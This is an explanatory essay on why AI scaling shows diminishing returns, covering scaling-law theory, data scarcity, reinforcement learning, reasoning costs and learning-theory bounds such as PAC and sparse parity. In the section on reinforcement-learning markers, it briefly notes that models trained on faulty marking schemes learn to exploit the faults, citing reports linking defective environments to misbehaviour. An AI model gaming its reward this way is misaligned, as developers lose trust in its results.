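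Number the concepts from the most to the least common, and suppose that concept k comes up in a fraction c/k^(1+s) of the training examples. The constant s sets how quickly concepts become rare, and c makes the fractions add up to one. Suppose also that a model learns a concept once it has seen it T times. After D examples it has met concept k about D × c/k^(1+s) times, so the rarest concept it knows is number

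n = (cD/T)^(1/(1+s)).

The model still does badly on examples that need a concept beyond n. Those examples make up a share of the total that is roughly proportional to 1/n^s. Putting in the value of n gives

reducible loss ∝ (D/T)^(−s/(1+s)),

which is a power law in the amount of data, with exponent s/(1+s). A similar argument covers size. If every concept takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N and the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−s).

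With s = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/k² and the arithmetic is easy:

| Training examples (D) | Exposures needed (T) | Concepts learned | Examples that need an unlearned concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 77 | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 100 | 246 | 0.25% |
| 1 million | 10 | 246 | 0.25% |
| 10 million | 10 | 779 | 0.08% |

D and T appear in the formula only as D/T, so a model that needs a tenth of the exposures does exactly as well as one with ten times the data. But the exponent doesn't contain T, so the next tenfold increase in data cuts the remaining failures by a factor of 3.2 whether a model needs 100 exposures or 10.

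In this theory, the complaint that language models have diminishing returns is independent of the complaint that they need too many examples to learn each concept. Even a learner that needed only one example of each concept would face diminishing returns, because it would still need more and more data to encounter the rarest ones.

The exponent would improve if knowing the common concepts made the rare ones easier to learn. If the number of exposures needed falls with rarity as 1/k^r, the same steps give an exponent of s/(1+s−r). With s = 1 and r = 0.5, it rises from 0.50 to 0.67. One would expect a good student to learn this way, but Michaud and colleagues don't build this into their model.

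They tested the theory by training small networks on 500 hidden rules. Under each rule, the answer depended on whether three particular positions in a 100-bit string held an odd number of ones. Some rules came up far more often than others. The networks learned each rule fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law because it combined hundreds of these sudden improvements.

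In real language models, Michaud and colleagues saw the loss on most tokens improve at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so most predictions seem to draw on many concepts together. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law frequencies that Michaud and colleagues had assumed, but its model suggests that networks learn many concepts gradually and in parallel.

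The exponents don't match well either. If the size exponent is a, the theory requires a data exponent of a/(1+a). For the original constants that gives 0.25, not far from the fitted 0.28. For the corrected 2024 constants it gives 0.26 against a fitted 0.37, which is a worse match. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports an error in the same direction, with the theory usually underestimating how fast loss falls during training. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead predicts the data exponent from two measured properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token.

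Michaud's theory is still a good explanation of why returns diminish, even though it is a poor way to calculate how fast.

### The case that the returns are hopeless

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord calculates an increase far larger than 49-fold. Using the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, he finds that lowering the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much computation. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the computation needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in methods they consider practical.

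Ord's figure is so much larger mainly because he halves the whole loss, using OpenAI's 2020 formula, which has no floor. With the 2024 constants, reducing the loss from 6 to 3 would take about 1,200 times the computation, though this comparison is rough because the two studies used different text. No amount of computation would then reduce it from 3 to 1.5, because the floor, E, is above 1.5.

He also points out that the best results in Hoffmann's chart bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and concludes that returns are even worse than a power law. This is true of total loss, but the floor alone would produce the bend even if the reducible loss followed a perfect power law.

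Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, make a similar argument from scientific computing. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, the error falls as the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. Scientists already find that computationally demanding. For language models, Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, and reducing the error tenfold then takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. With OpenAI's 2020 exponent for computation, 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times the computation. They conclude that it hardly matters whether models will hit a wall, because progress that requires such large increases in resources is unsustainable anyway.

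Critics replied that this ignores the floor. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer that a floor makes the diminishing returns worse. Once the reducible part of the loss is small next to E, the total loss barely moves, however steep the underlying power law is. They also cite earlier work by Sharma and Kaplan that gives a theoretical reason to expect small exponents. If the data vary along d independent dimensions, the exponent is about 4/d, so it falls below 0.1 when d is more than 40.

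Coveney and Succi's mathematics is right, but they treat the loss floor as error. The best possible forecast for a fair coin is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693 however much the forecaster studies the coin. This loss comes from the coin's unpredictability, not from any mistake in the forecast. Similarly, much of a language model's loss comes from choices that a writer could have made differently. They concede that loss is not a true measure of error and that mispredicting a word often has no consequences.

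The reducible loss is the fairer target, but halving it still takes tens of times as much computation, instead of a million times as much. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training computation grew about fourfold a year while better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three a year. Together these make twelvefold annual growth in effective computation, enough to halve the reducible loss about every 19 months. He says the better methods only reduce the computation needed by a constant factor and don't change the exponent.

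Ord thinks the practical value of AI may rise much faster than the technical measures do, and that a rich enough company could reach something extremely valuable before the costs become too high. He therefore doesn't conclude that companies are wasting their money.

### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

A model's value could rise faster than its accuracy because, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes, gains in accuracy compound over many steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693.

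This shows that small gains can be valuable, but they still take a lot of computation. Suppose the error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss. Halving the error rate then doubles the length of task a model can complete and, with the 2024 exponents, takes 49 times the computation. At the growth rates that Ord cites, task length would double about every 19 months. METR's recent figure is under four months. So either errors on tasks fall much faster than loss does, or most of the improvement comes from something other than size and data, such as reinforcement learning.

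The formula also assumes that each step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before. In the paper, Sinha, Arun and their colleagues tested this assumption with a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best openly available model in the experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

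Part of the cause was the models' own mistakes. The researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new errors the model made. Larger models did better when the record was long but correct, but wrong answers in it still made them less accurate. Errors are therefore not independent in these models, and the simple formula makes the models look better than they are.

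By contrast, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In another test, which asked for many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. These were the leading models of 2025. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where a model has to decide what the steps are.

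For more realistic tasks, Ord has proposed a model close to the simple formula. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises it as giving an AI agent a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Long tasks then get the same compounding benefit, but high reliability is hard to reach. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task has a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. Coveney and Succi's complaint that language models are too unreliable for science is stronger here than their argument about loss.

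### How much text is left

Each halving of the reducible loss also takes 6.7 times as much text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure allows for training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. On the 2024 constants, the third halving after Chinchilla would need 412 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate.

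*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples each year. If these trends continue, text will become scarcer than computation, and developers will want models to learn more from each token even if that takes much more computation.

The obvious way to get more out of limited text is to train on it repeatedly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but that further passes helped less and less until they added nothing. Kim and colleagues found that when they trained models on only 200 million tokens, too many passes made the loss on unseen text rise, because the models were memorising their training text. Muennighoff's formula can't show this rise because the loss it predicts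 always falls with more passes, and his team had left out most of the runs in which the loss rose.

Making the model bigger also stopped helping after a point. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, and the team could not get the loss below 3.75.

Much of the problem came from using too little weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount. With that change, bigger models performed better again, and the loss fell towards 3.43 as model size increased.

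Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models increased, and that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. This estimate assumes unlimited computation, but the usual method would still need 3.75 times as much text to match the best group they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion weights each.

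They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for the usual and improved methods had nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, so the saving was about the same at every amount of data. This matches Michaud's theory, which predicts that when a model needs fewer exposures to each concept, the whole curve shifts down without getting steeper. The gain is therefore limited. A fivefold saving in text cuts the data term in the 2024 formula by a little less than half.

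The largest of these experiments used about a ten-thousandth as much text as the largest K2-Horizon model, so the same factor may not hold for the leading models. In a more practical setting, Kim and colleagues gave an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further training on mathematical text. Eight copies, each trained on repeated passes over 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests when their predictions were combined. A single copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

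### Can models write their own training text?

Developers, including the K2 Team, already train models on a good deal of machine-written text. Whether this text can replace human writing depends on what it adds.

Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million weights write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did much better than the best one they had trained by the usual method, although its training data included no new human writing. They also trained a single small model on the combined output of eight models. It kept 83% of the group's advantage over one well-tuned model and took an eighth as much compute to run as the group.

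Other studies, cited by Kim and colleagues, found the opposite effect, called "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse. Coveney and Succi connect this to the loss of rare material. If a model underestimates how often unusual things happen, they appear less often in the text it generates, and the next model learns from that text. Kim and colleagues avoided collapse by keeping the real text in the training mixture.

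Rare concepts may explain both results. A model that has learned only the most common concepts can't write useful examples of the others, so its text can't teach them to a successor. The text can still help the successor learn more from the real examples in its training data, much as if each concept needed fewer exposures. To teach the missing concepts, the text has to contain information from another source, such as a stronger model or a human expert. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a test can supply that information by rejecting wrong answers, but most subjects people write about have no such check.

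## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning run into the same limits?

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 is much better at mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI got that improvement from reinforcement learning and from letting the model reason at length before it answers. Both methods also have diminishing returns, though for different reasons than pretraining.

### Better scores at the same loss

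Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so this later training cannot affect it. Reinforcement learning changes which of the model's possible answers it tends to give. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem in 2 of every 100 attempts because it occasionally uses the right method. If training rewards those two attempts, the model will use that method more often and might come to solve the problem 80 times in 100. It may still be no better at guessing the next word of a stranger's email.

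Longer reasoning leaves the loss unchanged for another reason. The test text is fixed, so the model can't add its working. When the model answers a question, it can write out its working first, and each line becomes part of the text it uses to make the next prediction.

Kaplan used the losses of OpenAI's models to show how far loss and capability can diverge. His capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*) and differ slightly from Epoch AI's public scores.

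| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. Scores also rose across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140, although their losses were nearly identical. Kaplan concludes that we can use a model's loss to estimate roughly the least it can do, but not the most.

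GPT-4.5 scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so a lower loss seems to help too. But some of that gain probably came from nine months of improvements to the training done after pretraining. GPT-4.1, a far cheaper model that OpenAI released less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, also scores 137.5 without long reasoning.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning alone. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, AI Futures Project guesses that OpenAI combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with further training on high-quality examples. Answers also got longer at the same time, and Epoch AI finds the effects of longer answers and reinforcement learning hard to separate.

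OpenAI's gains at a fixed loss may have slowed after the first big jump. o3 came eleven months after GPT-4o and scored 18 points more, a rate of about 20 points a year. GPT-5.2, with about the same loss, came eight months after o3 and scored 6 points more, or about 10 a year. Using the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro would raise that rate to 12. Two intervals are weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that the method's easiest gains came first.

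Ivanov found a still slower rate for open-weight models at a fixed loss, 6.9 points a year. This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov himself says this is far from certain. His data include no closed models, whose makers may divide their effort between pretraining and later training quite differently. OpenAI made nearly all its progress from 2023 to 2025 at a roughly constant loss, so for that company and period the ratio would have been close to 100%. Open-weight developers can also train on the output of stronger closed models, so some of their gains are easier than they would be for a company in the lead. His models also come from a period when pretraining was improving, so they can't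 show how fast a company would progress if it had to stop improving pretraining and moved all its researchers to reinforcement learning.

### How much a model can learn from a pass or a fail

Reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per attempt. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is largest when the result is hardest to guess:

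| Pass rate | Information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

At a pass rate of 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits of information, but 99 of every 100 attempts fail, and each failure provides almost none because it was already likely.

In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code works out to about 1.3 bits per token, so a 10,000-token passage carries about 13,000 bits that the model didn't already predict. An attempt of the same length at a programming problem carries at most one bit. Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that the move to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can gain per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

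In practice, the difference between easy and hard problems can be even larger. Developers often have the model attempt the same problem several times, then favour the attempts that did better than the group's average. With 16 attempts at a 1% pass rate, all 16 fail about 85% of the time, so no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing. If the model never passes, more computation doesn't help. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems near the limit of what the model can already do, and it depends on pretraining to get the model that far.

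But Ord's comparison doesn't account for what the bits describe. Most of the 13,000 bits in a passage of code concern details such as the names a programmer happened to choose, and some are unpredictable in principle, so no model could learn from them. The single bit from an attempt shows whether the model's own method worked on a task that somebody cares about.

A few such bits can improve a model a lot if it already has the necessary skills. Picking the best of 1,000 known strategies takes only about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Teaching the model one of those strategies from scratch would take far more. Pachocki has something like this in mind when he says other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Epoch AI judged it likely that extra computation brings larger gains in reasoning training than in pretraining, which would be very odd if every bit improved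 a model by the same amount.

Partial credit can greatly increase the information a model gets from each attempt. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a pass-or-fail score conveys an average of about 0.011 bits. Marking each step separately conveys 10 bits, roughly 900 times as much. Real steps depend on each other, which reduces the gain. A single mark from 0 to 10 for the whole attempt could convey at most about 3.5 bits.

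It is hard to find a marker that is reliable at every step. A computer can easily check a final number, but people often disagree about whether the third paragraph of an argument was a good idea, and a model trained on a faulty marking scheme learns to exploit the faults. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, says that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour. So reinforcement learning can run short of good tasks with reliable marking, much as pretraining can run short of text.

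### What a larger training run buys

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning improved with more computation in much the same way as pretraining had. For o3, the company increased both the training computation and the amount of reasoning about tenfold and still saw clear gains.

Ord calculated how much computation further gains would take, using OpenAI's charts for o1, which plotted accuracy on a mathematics competition against the logarithm of computation. About 100 times as much reasoning per question raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so the same rise would take 10,000 times as much training.

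He then compared this with pretraining. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times the pretraining computation of the one before. Other researchers had estimated that a model would need about 1,000 times as much reasoning to get the same benefit. Because the slope for reinforcement learning was half as steep, it would take 1,000², or a million, times as much reinforcement learning.

Companies could afford the first few tenfold increases in reinforcement learning because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In mid-2025, xAI's Grok 4 already used nearly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so some forecasters expected the burst of progress from reinforcement learning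 to be a one-off.

The million-fold figure is not a safe basis for a forecast, because it rests on slopes read from charts of a single exam and assumes that the training method stays the same. According to Faisal, Kaplan repeated a disclosure by his colleague Sam McCandlish that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵. The Claude models in Epoch AI's index that were released in the first seven months of 2026 all score at least 152, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Anthropic must have gained far more from better methods than from larger runs. These gains do not contradict Ord's slope for a fixed method, just as Magic's more efficient pretraining did not contradict the scaling laws.

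Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the slope directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They found that a model's pass rate on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C the computation spent, A the ceiling, M the computation needed to get halfway to it, and B the steepness.

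A hypothetical model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, M at 1,000 hours and B at 1, would reach 40% after 1,000 hours of computation, 56% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. The second tenfold increase would add less than a quarter as much as the first.

The team used the curve to forecast the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first half. It also let them distinguish two kinds of improvement that look alike in a short experiment. Many popular adjustments to the training method only lowered M, so the model reached the same ceiling sooner. Others raised the ceiling itself, and one of the most effective was to do the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely, which raised A from about 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings, so better pretraining can raise the limit on the reinforcement learning that follows.

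These problems had correct answers that the models failed to find, so such a ceiling doesn't come from unpredictable text, as the floor in a pretraining scaling law does. Each ceiling therefore applies only to one model, one method and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues have shown that a given run levels off, but this doesn't show that progress across the field will.

The 2026 scores show no sign of the field levelling off. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The pace was about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and about the same from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. However, the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 could have made up for weaker gains from reinforcement learning. Scores of finished models can't separate the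 two effects, so a company would have to publish the results of applying successive years' reinforcement learning to the same base model.

### Longer reasoning and its price

Ord has argued that much of the improvement reinforcement learning brought to the first reasoning models came from enabling them to make use of longer answers. If so, a developer keeps paying for the improvement after training ends, because longer answers cost more to produce.

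Accuracy tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of reasoning, at least over the middle of the range. This can happen when questions vary in how much reasoning they need. Suppose a model needs up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning to solve 20 of the questions on an exam, up to 10,000 for another 20, and up to 100,000 for 20 more. Each tenfold increase in the token limit then lets the model solve 20 more questions. Accuracy stops rising when more reasoning can't solve any of the remaining questions. For example, a model can't work out the date of an obscure treaty by reasoning if it never learned the date and has no way to look it up.

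The best-known early example is o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles by François Chollet in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. OpenAI's models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). An early version of o3, which OpenAI had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7% within the competition's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

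That extra computation cut the failure rate by a little less than half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. On the 2024 constants, halving the reducible part of pretraining loss takes about 49 times the computation. The two kinds of error aren't really comparable, but longer reasoning clearly has diminishing returns too. o3 achieved most of its gain over GPT-4o at the setting that used less computation.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, later put the cost of the more expensive setting at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year after the original result, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle, almost 390 times less. OpenAI achieved this without a noticeable improvement in pretraining loss. Prices may have fallen faster for these puzzles than for most tasks because many developers were working on them, but prices for other tasks have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price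 of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. At the median rate, falling prices would offset a 172-fold increase in cost in about 16 months.

Falling prices help most with abilities that models already have. Getting the best available result still means paying today's price, and if each new record needs much more reasoning than the last, new records could become unaffordable even as earlier results get cheaper. Ord sees signs of this in the rising hourly cost of AI on long tasks. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite about recent progress on METR's tasks.

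A comment on the Redwood Research post suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of task they can complete. METR's time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. If a 27-hour task now costs 27 times what a one-hour task cost then, the price per hour of human work hasn't changed, and customers who found the shorter task worth buying should also find the longer one worth buying. If it costs 200 times as much, each hour of work costs more than seven times what it did, and part of the longer horizon came from spending that customers may not keep up.

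## How many examples does a simple concept need, and how much computation?

Critics also complain that language models need too many examples to learn a simple rule. Learning theory gives the number of examples that is enough for any rule of a given length in bits, and that number is small. But finding the rule that fits those examples can take more computation than anyone will ever have.

### Why a short rule needs few examples

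In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined what it means to learn a rule from examples. Some source produces inputs at random, and an unknown rule labels each one "yes" or "no". The learner receives m labelled inputs and must produce its own rule. Valiant allowed the learner to be wrong on a small fraction ε of future inputs, because an input that turns up once in a billion draws will probably be missing from the examples. He also allowed it to fail altogether with a small probability δ, because the examples may be misleading by chance. A learner that meets this standard is "probably approximately correct", which gives PAC learning its name.

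Suppose that the learner considers only rules of b bits and picks any one that fits all m examples. The danger is that it picks a bad rule, meaning one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A short argument limits that danger:

1. A given bad rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. If the examples are independent, it fits all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
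3. There are at most 2^b rules of b bits, so the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most 2^b × e^(−εm).
4. This is no more than δ once m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the Occam bound, named after the principle that simple explanations are better. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that there are so few short rules that a bad one will rarely fit all the data by chance.

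For a rule of 128 bits, with ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound is (88.7 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 9,300 examples. With the same ε and δ, other lengths give:

| Length of the rule | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 44 bits | 3,500 |
| 128 bits | 9,300 |
| 1,000 bits | 70,000 |
| 1 million bits (125 kilobytes) | 69 million |

Each extra bit adds 69 examples. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 900, but raising the accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the total by ten.

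The bound depends on the length of the rule the learner finds, which may be much longer than the shortest rule that fits the examples. At 16 bits per weight, the largest K2-Horizon model is a rule of 6 trillion bits. Even if every token counted as an example, the bound would require more than 400 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 15.1 trillion, so the bound guarantees nothing about a model of that size. Such models do predict unseen text well, presumably because training leads to weights that amount to a much shorter rule than their raw size suggests.

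The proof also assumes independent examples, but consecutive sentences in a book are not independent. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that a reasonably fast computer program could have generated the inputs. The learner doesn't need to know which program. The method's share of mistakes still falls towards zero, at a rate that depends partly on how short that program is. However, the method is slow for rich classes of rules, and the true rule must belong to the class the learner is considering.

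### Could a cleverer learner manage with fewer?

The Occam bound gives a number of examples that is enough, but a better learning algorithm might need far fewer. The minimum that any algorithm needs depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which a class of rules can produce every possible pattern of answers.

Some rules of the form "yes to every number from t upwards" answer "yes" to a given number, and others answer "no". But no such rule answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to 8, or "yes" to the smaller number and "no" to the larger in any other pair. These rules therefore have a VC dimension of 1, although there are infinitely many of them. This makes the VC dimension useful where counting bits doesn't work, as with the regions of space to which Blumer et al. (1989) extended Valiant's model.

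Suppose that a class has VC dimension v, and take v inputs for which every pattern of answers is possible. The answer to one input then gives no information about the rest. Suppose also that a source shows one of these inputs most of the time and spreads a total probability of 8ε evenly over the others. A learner that has seen fewer than half of the rare inputs has to guess the answers to the ones it hasn't seen, and it will get about half of them wrong. Its error is then at least 8ε × ½ × ½ = 2ε, which is too high. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 1989 to prove that, for small ε and δ, there is a source for which every learner needs at least (v − 1)/(32ε) examples. For v = 128 and ε = 0.01, that is about 400 examples.

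A class of 2^b rules has a VC dimension of at most b, since v inputs have 2^v possible patterns of answers and each pattern needs its own rule. For the class of all b-bit rules, the VC dimension is close to b, because a program can consist of little more than a list of answers. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) note in *Computational Sample Complexity* that the general lower bound on the number of examples is within a logarithmic factor of the upper bound. So for any learner, there is some simple rule and some source on which it can't do much better than the Occam bound.

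A learner can manage with far fewer examples when it has fewer candidate rules to consider. Tenenbaum's subjects needed only four example numbers because only a handful of familiar rules were serious possibilities.

### Solomonoff's limit on mistakes

Ray Solomonoff found a different guarantee in 1964, one that doesn't need random examples. His ideal predictor starts with every possible program and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), so shorter programs count for more. It discards each program that makes a wrong prediction and answers by a weighted vote of the rest.

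Suppose a b-bit program produces the right answers. Each time the vote is wrong, the predictor discards programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−b), because the correct program is never discarded. The predictor therefore makes at most b mistakes. With a 128-bit program, it makes at most 128 mistakes, even if the questions go on forever.

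A similar limit holds when the source is partly random, like text. Goldberg and colleagues derive it for the excess loss, which is the predictor's loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows the source. The expected excess over the whole sequence is at most roughly the length of the source's program in bits. If a million-bit program generated a billion tokens, the expected excess would average at most about a thousandth of a bit per token.

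The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute it for every object or carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. His result shows how little data is needed to learn a simple source, but it doesn't provide a usable way to learn.

### Why "no free lunch" theorems don't contradict this

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems from the 1990s seem to rule out such guarantees. They show that, averaged over all possible rules, every learner does equally well on inputs it hasn't seen.

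Three bits can form eight different inputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labeling them "yes" or "no". After a learner has seen the labels of six inputs, four of those rules still fit. For each of the two unseen inputs, two of the four rules give "yes" and two give "no", so any guess is right half the time, averaged over the four rules.

But this average gives every rule equal weight, and almost all rules are lists of answers with no pattern. For inputs of 20 bits, there are 2^1,048,576 rules, and fewer than 2^129 of them have descriptions of 128 bits or less. A learner that prefers short rules does well on that fraction and, on average, slightly worse than chance on the rest. A preference for some rules over others that fit the same examples is called an inductive bias.

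The Occam bound is consistent with the theorems about patternless rules. Listing the answers for all 20-bit inputs takes about a million bits, so the bound comes to 73 million examples, far more than the million inputs that exist. The theorems would be a serious objection to machine learning if the rules people care about were typical of all possible rules, but then people couldn't learn them either.

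### Seventeen trillion candidates

A simple rule therefore needs few examples, but it can still be hard for the learner to find. One such rule is sparse parity, the kind of rule that Michaud and colleagues taught their small networks. The inputs are again strings of 100 bits, but now ten hidden positions matter instead of three, and the answer is "yes" if those positions contain an odd number of ones.

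There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so it takes 44 bits to specify one of them. Any two of these rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Each random example therefore eliminates about half of the wrong candidates that remain:

| Random examples seen | Wrong candidates left, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 trillion |
| 20 | 17 million |
| 40 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.015 |
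| 55 | 0.0005 |

After 55 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is at most about 1 in 2,000. The Occam bound for 44 bits is far higher, at 3,500 examples, because it also has to exclude rules that are wrong only slightly more than 1% of the time, while every wrong rule here is wrong half the time.

The 55 examples are almost certainly enough to determine the rule, but the learner still has to find it. Checking the candidates one by one would take about 35 trillion steps, or ten hours at a billion steps a second. A well-known shortcut takes a modern computer only seconds or minutes. It splits the ten positions into two sets of five, computes the answers each of the 75 million possible sets of five would give on the examples, and looks for two sets whose answers combine to match the labels.

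The shortcut soon becomes impractical as puzzles grow. With 20 hidden positions out of 1,000, the rule takes 138 bits to specify, and about 150 examples identify it. The number of examples slightly less than triples, but the shortcut now requires listing 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten positions. At a billion sets per second, that would take about eight million years.

With more examples, the learner can solve equations instead of searching. Each position has an unknown that is 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't, and each example gives an equation that says whether a sum of these unknowns is odd or even. Take a three-bit version with unknowns s₁, s₂ and s₃. If the answer for 110 is "yes", s₁ + s₂ is odd. If the answer for 011 is also "yes", s₂ + s₃ is odd, and if the answer for 111 is "no", s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. Adding s₃ to the odd sum s₁ + s₂ makes it even, so s₃ = 1. The second equation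 then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so positions 1 and 3 count.

This method, Gaussian elimination, needs as many independent equations as there are unknowns. For 100-bit inputs, 110 random examples are enough 99.9% of the time. The number of steps grows roughly as the number of examples times the square of the input length, according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). That is about a million steps for 100-bit inputs and a billion, or about a second's work, for 1,000-bit inputs. On the larger puzzle, increasing the number of examples from 150 to about 1,010 avoids eight million years of searching.

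Nobody knows whether a fast method could learn from close to the smaller number of examples. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) lists a version of this question as open, namely whether the number of examples a fast learner needs can depend on the size of the hidden formula instead of the length of the input.

### What a little noise does

If 5% of the labels are wrong, at random, the number of examples needed to identify the rule rises only a little. Each label then carries at most 0.71 bits of information about the rule, so the learner needs at least 62 examples instead of 44.

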